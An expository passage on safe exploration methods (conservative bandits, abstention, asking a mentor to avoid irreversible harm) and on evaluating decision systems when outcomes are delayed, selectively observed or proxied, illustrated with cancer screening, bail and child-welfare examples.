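Researchers usually study this problem as a multi-armed bandit. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions and sees only that action's reward. A common method, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), computes a range of plausible average rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest upper end. An action that UCB has rarely tried has a wide range, so UCB soon picks it. If the results are poor, the range narrows and UCB drops the action.

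UCB's regret against the best single action grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. That is on the order of 100 extra bad outcomes for 10,000 patients and 1,000 for a million, so the average loss per patient falls from 1% to 0.1%. Because the guarantee lets later successes make up for early failures, it does little to protect the first patients treated.

### A budget for trials

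Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. They require the learner to stay close to a baseline policy throughout. Let $\mu_0$ be the baseline's average reward and $\mu_{I_s}$ the average reward of the action chosen in round $s$. The constraint is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad\text{for every } t.$$

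The budget is the left side minus the right side. Each use of the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it. Trying an action with average reward $\mu$ changes it by $\mu-(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, which is negative if the action is much worse than the baseline.

Suppose the programme's radiologists choose the follow-up for patients with suspicious scans, and 90% of their choices are right. A right choice scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the average must stay at or above 81%. Each patient treated in the usual way adds 0.09 to the budget, and a trial that is certain to fail subtracts 0.81. One hundred baseline patients therefore add 9, enough for 11 failed trials. The success rate is then 90 out of 111, or 81.1%, and a twelfth failure would lower it to 80.4%.

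| True success rate of the new follow-up | Change in budget per trial | Trials that 100 baseline patients pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.81 | 11 |
| 50% | −0.31 | 29 |
| 70% | −0.11 | 81 |
| 85% | +0.04 | no limit |

If every trial fails, the learner can use at most one patient in ten for trials, so $\alpha$ is also the maximum share of patients the programme can experiment on in the worst case.

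The learner doesn't know the success rates in the table, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses the lower ends of its ranges. In each round, it calculates what the budget would be after trying the action that UCB proposes, counting every trial at the lowest plausible reward for its action. If the result is zero or more, it tries the action, and otherwise it uses the baseline. The lowest plausible reward of an untried action is 0, so the first trial can only come after nine baseline patients, who contribute 9 × 0.09 = 0.81.

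The ranges narrow slowly. With Wu and colleagues' simplest range and a 5% chance of error, 95 successes in 100 trials of a single alternative show only that its success rate is at least 37%. The learner therefore has to count those trials as a loss of 44, which takes about 490 baseline patients to cover. If the follow-up does work 95% of the time, the trials would have added 14 to the budget. Tighter ranges would reduce this gap. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares Conservative UCB with a hypothetical version that can check the true budget, which separates the performance lost to the limit from the performance lost to not knowing how much budget is left.

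The constraint applies to expected rewards, so bad luck can push the actual success rate below 81%. It also applies to the total, so the programme can meet it even if all 11 patients in the trials receive the wrong follow-up. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, in which the expected reward must reach $(1-\alpha)$ of the baseline's in every round. Under this constraint, the learner cannot use a surplus from earlier rounds to offset a risky trial. Each patient's follow-up must have at least an 81% chance of being right, so the learner can try an action only if its experience with other actions already shows that the action meets this threshold.

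### What the limit costs

A simple way to respect the limit is to save the whole budget before exploring, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst. If UCB could lose up to 300 successes over the life of the programme (an invented figure), the learner would first treat 300/0.09, or about 3,300, patients in the usual way and then run UCB freely. In the worst case, this multiplies UCB's regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 11 in the programme.

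Conservative UCB mixes trials with baseline rounds and does much better. With $K$ alternatives and $T$ rounds, its regret is, apart from logarithmic factors, at most of the order

$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

The first term is UCB's ordinary regret. The second is the extra regret from meeting the limit, and it hardly grows with time. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every algorithm that meets the limit incurs extra regret of this order, even if it has to meet the limit only in the last round. But an algorithm with only a last-round limit can experiment heavily at the start. In their simulations, one such method had low regret but broke the limit in the early rounds.

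The extra loss is small when the baseline is nearly as good as the best action, because each extra baseline round then loses little. It is larger if the rewards of the alternatives can change arbitrarily, even adversarially. For that case, Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the extra loss that grows as $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, a factor of 123 instead of 11 for the programme. They leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce the loss.

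### Different patients and lasting effects

In a plain bandit, each action has the same average reward in every case. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, let the reward depend on features of the case and the action, such as a patient's age and the type of test. They assume the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights $\theta$ for every case. Each trial then provides information about actions the learner has never taken. If the learner has tried a biopsy on many patients aged 50 and 70, it can put a lower bound on the expected reward of a biopsy at 60.

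The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then checks whether that action stays within the budget under the least favourable weights, and uses the baseline if it doesn't. With high probability, the algorithm meets the constraint in every round and uses the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. It also works, though somewhat less well, when the baseline's reward is unknown.

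In 1,000 simulated runs with 100 actions and four features, the baseline was the tenth-best action. The cautious algorithm always met the constraint, while the ordinary one broke it in a large share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small. The cautious algorithm was slower to find the best action but caught up. The simulated rewards were linear, as the proof assumes. With a nonlinear pattern, such as a biopsy that is safe at 50 and 70 but dangerous at 60, the lower limit would be wrong.

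Both versions assume that one decision does not affect the next case. In reinforcement learning, actions change the state in which the learner makes its next decision. If the programme sends too many patients for biopsies, the clinic's waiting list grows, and later patients do worse even if the radiologists take over. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that using the baseline may then fail to rebuild the budget, because the baseline starts from a worse state than it would have reached by itself.

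Even stating the constraint is hard in this setting. A learner can't guarantee that it will match the rewards the baseline would actually have received, since bad luck could make even the best policy fall short. A guarantee about long-run averages would still allow very poor performance early on. Garcelon and colleagues instead compare the expected total reward of the policies used so far with what the baseline would have been expected to earn if it had been used from the start.

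Their algorithm estimates how actions change the state, proposes an optimistic policy, and checks it against a pessimistic estimate of the total. Because it has to follow a policy for a stretch of time, it makes the check for the longest stretch the policy might run. Regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but the number of baseline steps can grow at the same rate, whereas a bandit algorithm needs almost no more of them as time goes on. If the task restarts at fixed intervals, the number grows only logarithmically.

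In a simulated stockroom with space for six items, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The cautious learner met the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps, while the ordinary learner often broke it. But no outcome in a stockroom is permanent, and the proof assumes that the system keeps returning to every state under any policy, so it doesn't cover irreversible outcomes such as a patient's death. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether a cautious learner can do without this assumption.

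### Losses that no budget can cover

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) identifies two premises in the earlier work, and all these budgets depend on them. The first is that a single step can do only a limited amount of harm. The second is that the baseline has slack, meaning it does better than the constraint requires by a known margin. When $\alpha = 0$, the baseline only just meets the constraint and never adds to the budget, so the learner can't try anything that might be worse.

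The programme can create slack by accepting a larger $\alpha$, but it may be unable to limit the harm. Suppose that one wrong follow-up could kill a patient, and the director counts this as a reward of −100. One trial could then use up 100.81 of slack, which takes about 1,120 baseline patients to build up. If the harm has no limit, no number of patients is enough. A director may also refuse to count later successes as compensation for a death, whatever reward value the death is assigned.

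Liaw and Plaut drop the first premise. Their learner has a policy that works well on familiar cases, but no one to ask for help. For each new case, it either commits to the policy's action or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner sees the outcome of committing only if it commits.

To generalize from one case to another, a learner needs an assumption about how their rewards are related. Liaw and Plaut describe each case by $n$ numbers, place the most familiar case at the origin, and measure unfamiliarity by the distance $\|x\|$ from it. They assume that committing has a positive reward at the origin and that the reward for committing differs between any two cases by at most $L$ times their distance, a condition called Lipschitz continuity. They measure regret against a learner that makes the better of the two choices on every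 case.

Their first theorem concerns a learner that always commits on its first case, as standard algorithms do when they begin by trying every action. Suppose the average distance of new cases from the origin is infinite. This can happen even though every single distance is finite, for example if the chance of a distance greater than $R$ is $1/R$ for every $R$ above 1. Let the reward for committing be $1-L\|x\|$, which satisfies all the assumptions. Abstaining would earn 0, so the expected regret on the first case alone is at least

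$$E\big[0-(1-L\|x_1\|)\big]=L\,E\|x_1\|-1=\infty .$$

The learner has to check how unfamiliar a case is before committing. Waiting for a fixed number of cases before the first commitment doesn't help, because the next case is just as likely to be far away. If the distances are bounded or very large ones are rare enough, the average distance is finite and this theorem doesn't apply.

The second theorem shows that caution may not be enough. Suppose there are $T$ cases, all at distance $T$ from the origin, and two possible worlds. Committing earns 1 on every case in the good world and $1-LT$ on every case in the bad one. The learner can't tell the worlds apart until it commits. If it never commits, it misses a reward of $T$ in the good world. If it commits even once, it loses at least $LT-1$ in the bad one. If the two worlds are equally likely, the expected regret is therefore at least the smaller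 of $T/2$ and $(LT-1)/2$. For 1,000 cases and $L=1$, that is about 500, and the average regret per case doesn't shrink as the number of cases grows.

### Exploring inside a trusted region

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores near the origin and abstains elsewhere. It draws a ball around the origin with radius $\ln T$ and never commits outside it. It divides the ball into small boxes of width $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps a separate record for each one. In box $B$, with average observed reward $\hat\mu_B$ after $k$ commitments, it stops committing for good once

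$$\hat\mu_B+\gamma(k)+L\sqrt{n}\,w<0,$$

where $\gamma(k)$ allows for chance and the last term for differences between cases in the same box. Until then it commits. Inside the ball the algorithm is therefore as optimistic as UCB, but the ball limits the loss from any one commitment to roughly $L\ln T$, or about $9L$ for 10,000 cases.

If the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret grows more slowly than $T$. Apart from logarithmic factors, the part from inside the ball is of the order

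$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)} .$$

The exponent approaches 1 as the number of features $n$ rises. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the average regret takes 8 times as many cases with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten. For 10,000 cases, one feature gives about 400 boxes, but two features give about 27,000, which is more than the number of cases. A scan has far more than two features, so a clinic would first have to compress it into one or two numbers that still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

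Abstaining outside the ball also adds to the regret. If a case lies farther than $R$ from the center with probability $1/R$, the radius for a million cases is 13.8, and the learner abstains on 7% of them even if they are harmless. The algorithm must also be given $L$ and the amount of noise in advance.

The result bounds average regret, which is weaker than guaranteeing that no irreparable error will occur. The radius grows with the number of cases, so a longer programme permits a worse single mistake. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed number of cases, because enough later gains could make up for any finite loss. A clinic that has set a limit on the harm one patient may face should choose the radius from that limit and accept that the regret bound may no longer hold.

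### Asking a mentor

If a person is available, the learner can find out about an action without trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can defer to a mentor by asking what to do in the current case, and that keeps the answer for later. The learner never observes how dangerous an action was, since in practice people see only whether a disaster happened.

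The goal is to get through all $T$ cases without a catastrophe, their word for any irreparable harm. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe on case $t$, given that none has happened before. The overall probability of avoiding it is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t .$$

A small risk per case adds up. A system that is safe with probability 99.9% on each case has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 cases safely. To raise that chance to 99%, it needs a risk of about one in 100,000 per case. Ordinary guarantees are far too weak because they only make the average regret per case approach zero. Here, the total regret, which is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's, has to approach zero as $T$ grows.

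The learner needs some reason to believe that old answers apply to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation. Let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. For any two cases $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

Following the mentor's advice for a similar case is almost as safe as following the mentor's advice for this one. The mentor does not have to be the best possible decision maker.

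Even so, a learner that asks about a vanishing share of cases is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. A coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. The wrong action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so an answer in one section provides no information about the next.

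Suppose a million cases are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the learner can ask 100 questions, with $L=1$. It asks nothing in at least 9,900 sections, so it guesses there and is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes roughly 495,000 wrong actions, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of disaster. If disasters could keep happening, the expected number would be about 12, and the chance of avoiding all of them is less than 1 in 100,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided them. Local generalisation keeps the risk of each mistake low, but the learner makes so many mistakes that the total risk is still high.

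The mentor in this proof follows a rule that may switch between the two actions thousands of times, but many real rules are simpler. If the mentor orders a biopsy for every spot above a certain size, the learner can use the mentor's answers on 100 randomly chosen spots to locate the cut-off to within about 2% of the size range. It can then ask about spots inside that interval and act on its own outside it.

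Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of cases with a question vanish if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They allow two versions of this condition:

- The class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible combination. For a single cut-off this is 1. The new cases must also be reasonably spread out, so that nobody can keep choosing cases right at the cut-off.
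- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes that even a hostile choice of cases can force on a good learner. The cases can then arrive in any order, but the condition excludes some simple classes, including cut-offs on a continuous scale.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each rule in a finite list that approximates the class. It asks the mentor about a small random share of cases and lowers the weight of rules whose action differs from the mentor's. For every other case, it picks a rule at random according to the weights and looks up the nearest past case in which the mentor chose that rule's action. If that case is too far away, it asks the mentor. Learning the weights limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one, so the total harm is at most the product of the two limits.

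These results describe what happens as the number of cases, $T$, grows without limit. With $n$ features, the bound on questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million cases, this bound is 10% of cases with one feature and 72% with ten. The bound on regret is 0.01 with one feature and 0.52 with ten, and 0.52 is of little use as a bound on a probability.

The guarantee's value also depends on how reliable the mentor is. If a radiologist avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% on each case, the chance of getting through 10,000 cases without one is almost zero, so a learner that does much worse would still have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to automate a high-stakes task if no nearly perfect mentor exists for it.

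### When a mistake changes everything after it

A system can avoid catastrophe and still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds an ordinary reward and allows actions to change the state permanently. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, a learner can only guess which is which.

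Many earlier guarantees avoid the difficulty by defining regret against a good policy on the states that the learner itself reached. If a wrong choice leads to a state where every action earns the same low reward, the learner counts as performing perfectly from then on. In the 2025 work, the learner and the mentor start in the same state and then each follow their own policy, so the learner's regret includes everything it lost by ending up in a bad state.

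The proof builds on existing algorithms. The researchers start with a learner that receives the right answer after every case and run it only on a random sample of cases, which limits the number of questions. They then add the distance check, so that the learner also asks about unfamiliar states. The resulting learner avoids catastrophe and needs fewer questions than the 2024 algorithm. For a million cases and ten features, the bound on questions falls from 72% of cases to 53%, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

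The last step needs no change to the algorithm, because the learner never sees the probabilities of catastrophe and so behaves the same way whatever they are. One run therefore satisfies the safety bound for every set of probabilities that fits local generalisation. Applying the bound to a set that reflects how actions lead from one state to another limits how much reward the learner loses compared with the mentor. As the number of steps grows, the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor a question both approach zero, even if the number of possible states is infinite. Earlier work with a mentor proved such results only for a finite number of states, where a learner can eventually ask about each one.

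The drawback is again an exponential dependence on the number of features. The mentor must also answer before the learner acts and follow one fixed rule throughout.

### What each method assumes about an untried action

Each of these results replaces missing experience with an assumption about what an untried action could do.

| Work | Why an untried action can't be arbitrarily bad | What else the learner needs |
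|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Average rewards lie between 0 and 1 | A baseline with slack |
| Kazerouni and colleagues | The same, and rewards are a weighted sum of known features | A baseline with slack |
| Garcelon and colleagues | Rewards are limited and the system can always return to every state | A baseline with slack |
| Liaw and Plaut | Reward changes at a limited rate with distance from a familiar case | A harmless way to abstain |
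| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The mentor's advice for a similar case is almost as safe | A mentor with a rule from a known, simple class |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, even if actions have permanent effects | The same kind of mentor |

A clinic can check some of these more easily than others. Its records show how well the baseline performs, and its doctors can usually say whether a wrong follow-up means a wasted appointment or a possible death. If the harm is only a wasted appointment, a budget is enough and requires no assumption about similar patients.

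A harmless way to abstain is harder to find in practice than in the model. In screening, an unread scan may hide a growing tumour, so abstaining is safe only if a radiologist picks up the case. The clinic could then also record the radiologist's answers and use them as a mentor's advice, which is evidence that Liaw and Plaut's learner lacks.

The assumptions about similarity are the hardest to check, because the evidence would have to come from cases nobody has tried. Plaut and colleagues compare two X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and one with a 3.1 mm spot. The risk of cancer is probably about the same in both. If it jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different patients as alike. The learner would need a measure that puts them far apart, but someone would have to know about the jump to choose one. Their learner doesn't need the value of $L$, or a description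 of how the features represent a case, as long as it can detect when a case is unfamiliar. This is still a demanding condition, as the new scanner example showed.

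## Outcomes that arrive late or are never seen

A certificate needs the true answer for each calibration case, and a learner that explores needs the result of each trial. The methods so far assume that both arrive promptly. In practice, this can fail in four ways:

- The outcome comes late. A patient whose tumour the screening missed may feel well for years.
- The outcome appears only after certain decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if a judge releases that person.
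- The decision changes the outcome. When a social worker visits a family after a report of child abuse, the visit may make the child safer.
- The records contain a stand-in. Courts want to predict crime, but their data show arrests.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use causal diagrams in *Ground(less) Truth* to work out which faults of this kind affect a given task. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Longer follow-up, for example, fixes the first fault but not the last.

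### Errors that take time to surface

Suppose that half of the cancers the model misses surface within a year, and half of the remaining ones in each year after that. If a one-year audit finds missed cancers in 1% of the kept cases, the true rate is 2%. In general,

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}}{F(t)},$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of missed cancers that surface within time $t$. An upper bound needs the same correction. For 5 missed cancers in 500 kept scans, the 95% bound rises from 2.1% to 4.2%.

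The programme can estimate $F(t)$ from earlier patients whose follow-up is nearly complete. If the one-year share is somewhere between 40% and 60%, the true rate is between 1.7% and 2.5%. The correction also assumes that the current model misses the same kinds of tumour as the earlier readers did. If it misses mostly slow-growing ones, a smaller share will surface in the first year, and doubling the observed rate will give too low an estimate.

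Delay can also make a worse model look better. Suppose the old model misses cancers in 2% of its kept cases and has two years of follow-up, so the audit shows 1.5%. Its replacement misses 2.4% but has only one year of follow-up, so the audit shows 1.2%. The director can avoid this mistake by comparing both models one year after the scans, when the figures are 1.0% and 1.2%.

### Outcomes seen only after certain decisions

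Researchers call the second fault the selective labels problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says it arises because the data come from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

The screening programme has this problem too. Patients the model flags get a biopsy, which reveals any false alarms, but those it clears usually get no further test, so most missed cancers are among the cases without an observed outcome.

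Suppose the programme knows the outcome for 3,000 of its 5,000 kept scans and finds 60 errors, an error rate of 2%. The other 2,000 scans could contain any number of errors from 0 to 2,000. If $q$ is the share of kept cases with an outcome and $e$ the error rate among them, the selective risk $R$ satisfies

$$qe\;\le\; R\;\le\; qe+(1-q).$$

Here $q$ is 60% and $e$ is 2%, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 1.2% and 41.2%. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow this range. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) point out in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the error rate on labelled cases can converge to the wrong value even if the sample grows without limit.

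These worst-case bounds need no assumption about the missing outcomes, but they are usually too wide to be useful. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows them by assuming a limit on how much outcomes differ between seen and unseen cases with the same recorded features. If the programme assumes that the unseen error rate is at most 5 percentage points above the seen rate of 2%, the unseen rate is at most 7%, and selective risk is at most 1.2% + 40% × 7% = 4%.

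The director can also work backwards from the 6% limit. Selective risk stays within it as long as the unseen error rate is at most 12%, six times the seen rate. Doctors can then discuss whether a difference that large is plausible. Rambachan and colleagues do a similar calculation for personal loans at an Australian bank, where a benchmark credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They report how strong the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to vanish.

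### Outcomes that the decision changes

Suppose a model flags 100 families, and in 40 of them a child would come to harm if nobody intervened. Social workers visit all 100 families and prevent the harm in 20. The records then show harm in the other 20, so 80 alarms look false when only 60 were. A certificate based on these records would overstate the model's error rate, and a model retrained on them would underestimate the risk to children in such families.

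The bias can also make a model look better than it is. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, describe doctors who expect a patient to do badly and withdraw treatment, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

Even if the agency followed up every family, it couldn't observe what would have happened to a visited family without the visit. It would have to compare visited families with similar families that received no visit, ideally chosen at random. Importance weighting then gives the average outcome under either decision. Few agencies would leave a child in suspected danger to get this estimate, so agencies may have to limit such comparisons to borderline reports.

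### Proxies

Guerdan and colleagues list re-arrest as a proxy for recidivism (committing further crimes). Under this proxy, a released person who commits a crime and is never caught counts as a success, and an innocent person whom the police arrest counts as a failure. The certificate can therefore be wrong about crime even if it is valid for arrests.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model disagrees with the arrest records in 2% of cases and the records disagree with the truth in 10%. Because there are only two possible answers, the model is wrong about crime exactly when one disagreement occurs without the other. Its true error rate is therefore between 8% and 12%. Even a model that matched the arrest records perfectly would be wrong in 10% of cases.

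A proxy can also be wrong more often for one group than another. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a measure of patients' needs. Black patients in the United States often have lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm could give priority to white patients over Black patients who were sicker.

### Checking a random sample

The most dependable remedy for selective labels is to randomly sample the cases whose outcomes are unknown and find out what happened. If the programme thoroughly follows up 100 of the 2,000 patients and finds 3 errors, the estimated error rate for the whole unseen group is 3%, and estimated selective risk is 1.2% + 40% × 3%, or 2.4%. The 95% upper bound on the unseen error rate is 7.6%, which lowers the upper limit on selective risk for these 5,000 scans from 41.2% to 4.2%.

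An error estimate from a random check assumes that the cases are chosen at random, the check finds the true answer, and everyone chosen takes part. If 20 of the 100 patients don't come back, the worst case is 23 errors instead of 3. A clinic also can't order biopsies for healthy-looking patients just to audit a model. It might use a more sensitive scan or a second radiologist instead, but then the label is a proxy again. In bail decisions, a random check would mean releasing some defendants whom judges consider dangerous.

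### Weighting the outcomes that are available

If some kinds of cases are more likely to have an outcome than others, an analyst can reweight the available outcomes, as with incomplete expert answers. For example, the programme's 3,000 outcomes might cover most of group A but fewer than half of group B.

| Group | Kept scans | Scans with an outcome | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
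| A | 2,500 | 2,000 | 20 | 1.25 | 25 |
| B | 2,500 | 1,000 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |

The estimated total is 125 errors in 5,000 scans, or 2.5%. The raw figure of 2% was too low because it gave too little weight to the harder group.

As before, this works only if, within each group, the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the outcome is observed. If patients in group B came back because they felt ill, the model's errors would be overrepresented among the observed outcomes. Judges may likewise base their decisions on a defendant's behaviour in court, which the data don't record.

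Every kind of case must also have some chance of having its outcome observed, a condition called positivity. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that expert decisions often violate this condition. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no such defendant is ever released, there are no observed outcomes to weight.

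### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Judges differ in how readily they release people, and courts often assign cases to them roughly at random. A defendant whom one judge detained might have gone free under another. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction and test it on data from healthcare, insurance and criminal justice.

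Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail, meaning they miss court or commit a crime. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 90 fail. To test an algorithm at the strict judge's release rate, the analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900 releases and removes the 200 that the algorithm rates riskiest. If 60 of the failures were among those 200, the algorithm would have 75 failures, 15 fewer than the strict judge. The analyst knows the outcome for everyone who remains because the lenient judge released all of them.

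Contraction can't test an algorithm that would release more than 90% of people. It also leaves out the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained, even if the algorithm would have released some of them. Rambachan and colleagues point out that contraction gives a single value when the data allow a range.

Chen and colleagues work out what such comparisons can establish by treating the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the decision but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. Since both judges receive the same mix of defendants, the failure rate if everyone were released must be consistent with both judges' records. The lenient judge's record is consistent with a rate of 13.5% to 23.5%, depending on how the 100 detained people would have behaved, and the strict judge's with 9% to 39%. The true rate must therefore be between 13.5% and 23.5%.

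An exact figure requires a further assumption. For two judges, Chen and colleagues' formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases:

$$\frac{0.135-0.090}{0.90-0.70}=22.5\%.$$

This is correct if the extra people whom the lenient judge releases are no riskier, on average, than all defendants with the same recorded features. But judges try to release the safest people first, so the extra ones are probably riskier than average. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for most purposes. They derive the tightest bounds that hold without it and train classifiers to do well in the worst case those bounds allow.

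Another approach extrapolates to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. The failure rate among released defendants is 12.9% for the strict judge and 15% for the lenient one, and a straight line through these points reaches about 16% at full release. The same records thus give 22.5% or about 16%, depending on the assumption. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes. They report that the correction made their predictions more accurate and removed the discrimination they measured.

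These methods are less reliable when judges differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with 600 negligent people and 400 diligent ones. One judge finds 95% of the negligent and 5% of the diligent liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. Overall, they find 59% and 51% of people liable, so the first judge seems slightly stricter but is in fact much more accurate. If the truth came out only for people found liable, the formula above would put the share of negligent people at 0.24/0.08, or 300%, when the true share is 60%. Radiologists also differ in skill, so a clinic that compares those who order many biopsies with those who order few could make the same mistake.

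### Using cases on which experts agree

When every expert rejects a certain kind of case, its outcomes are missing, but the rejections may reflect knowledge that isn't in the records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova therefore train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that experts will investigate a case, the researchers use the experts' "no" as the label. Otherwise, they use observed outcomes.

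They tried this on calls to the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 47,305 children. The models predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within 730 days, which the county can learn only if it investigates. Adding the experts' labels made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because the workers confidently rejected few calls. It helped in a partly synthetic version with many more confident rejections. In that version, the model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the rejected cases, and testing it only on observed outcomes didn't reveal this. But the researchers had constructed that version so that the confident rejections were correct.

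A confident prediction may also reflect one person's habits, for example if the same worker takes all the calls on Saturday nights. The 2021 method checks for this by estimating how much the prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. It treats experts as agreeing on a case only if no small group of them determines the prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this version on emergency-room records with 20 simulated triage experts. The model learned to predict hospital admission, but the simulation also gave priority to patients over 65 or in severe pain. They used AUC to measure how well each model ranked patients. AUC is the chance that a model places a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't.

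| How the simulated experts behaved | Trained on outcomes only | With agreed expert labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on some patients, poor on others (five versions) | 0.796 | 0.858 to 0.860 |
| Half screened out all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All wrongly screened out 80% of women who needed priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert saw 95% of women and screened out all of them | 0.795 | 0.801 |
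| All screened out all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The last row is the failure case that the researchers predicted. When all experts share a bias and follow it almost without exception, it is impossible to distinguish from expertise using the records alone, and the model learns it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the new labels change the model's selection rate for each group. The gap between the rates for women and men shifted by 59 percentage points in the failure case and by 10 to 21 points in the three other tests with biased experts. A large shift is a reason to investigate, though it could also mean that the labels have corrected an old bias.

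The main simulations gave the model an admission outcome for every patient, so they mostly test the remedy for a poor proxy. The 2021 results from Allegheny County also mostly test that remedy. Adding the agreed labels there made the model better at finding cases in which social workers confirmed the report or offered services, and left it about as good at predicting removal from home. The researchers could check this only on calls the county had investigated.

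If an operator computes a certificate from labels that experts agreed on, the certificate bounds only the system's disagreement with those experts on those cases. The same is true when a radiologist's readings serve as the labels.

### Systems that learn from their own deferrals

Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, argue that missing data make learning to defer impractical in many workplaces. Their example is fraud detection, where analysts might review 5% of online purchases, mostly those on which the model is unsure. The shop learns whether a purchase was fraudulent only if the purchase goes through. The records therefore lack analysts' decisions on the easy cases and true outcomes for the declined purchases.

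A company can't easily retrain its deferral system on these records, because the training methods need both kinds of information. Predicting the missing human answers is unreliable when the analysts have seen only the hard cases. Leitão and colleagues also object that joint training lets the model perform poorly on cases it is likely to defer, so it can't give the analysts useful advice on those cases or replace them when they are away. They add that the usual methods don't account for how many cases each analyst can handle.

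Surcharges for limited staff time, two-stage training and selective requests for expert answers ease some of these problems, but the company still doesn't learn whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent. It could find out for a small random share of suspicious purchases by letting them go through, but this would allow some fraud.

A card company can compare two fraud-detection systems without knowing whether the purchases they decline were honest, if it assigns purchases to the systems at random. Suppose both decline 3% of purchases, but the first approves fraud in 0.2% of all its purchases and the second in 0.3%. The first is better at that decline rate.

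### Learning while outcomes are pending

Delay adds to the regret of a system that learns while in use. If each result arrives $d$ cases late, UCB may choose a bad action up to $d$ more times before dropping it. If the action is worse than the best one by $\Delta$ per case, this adds at most $d\Delta$ to the regret.

If 20 patients a week need a follow-up decision and each outcome takes a year to arrive, $d$ is 1,040. A new follow-up that is right 10 percentage points less often could cause about 104 extra wrong choices. This extra regret doesn't grow with the length of the programme. It is about as large as UCB's ordinary regret over 10,000 patients, but matters little over a million.

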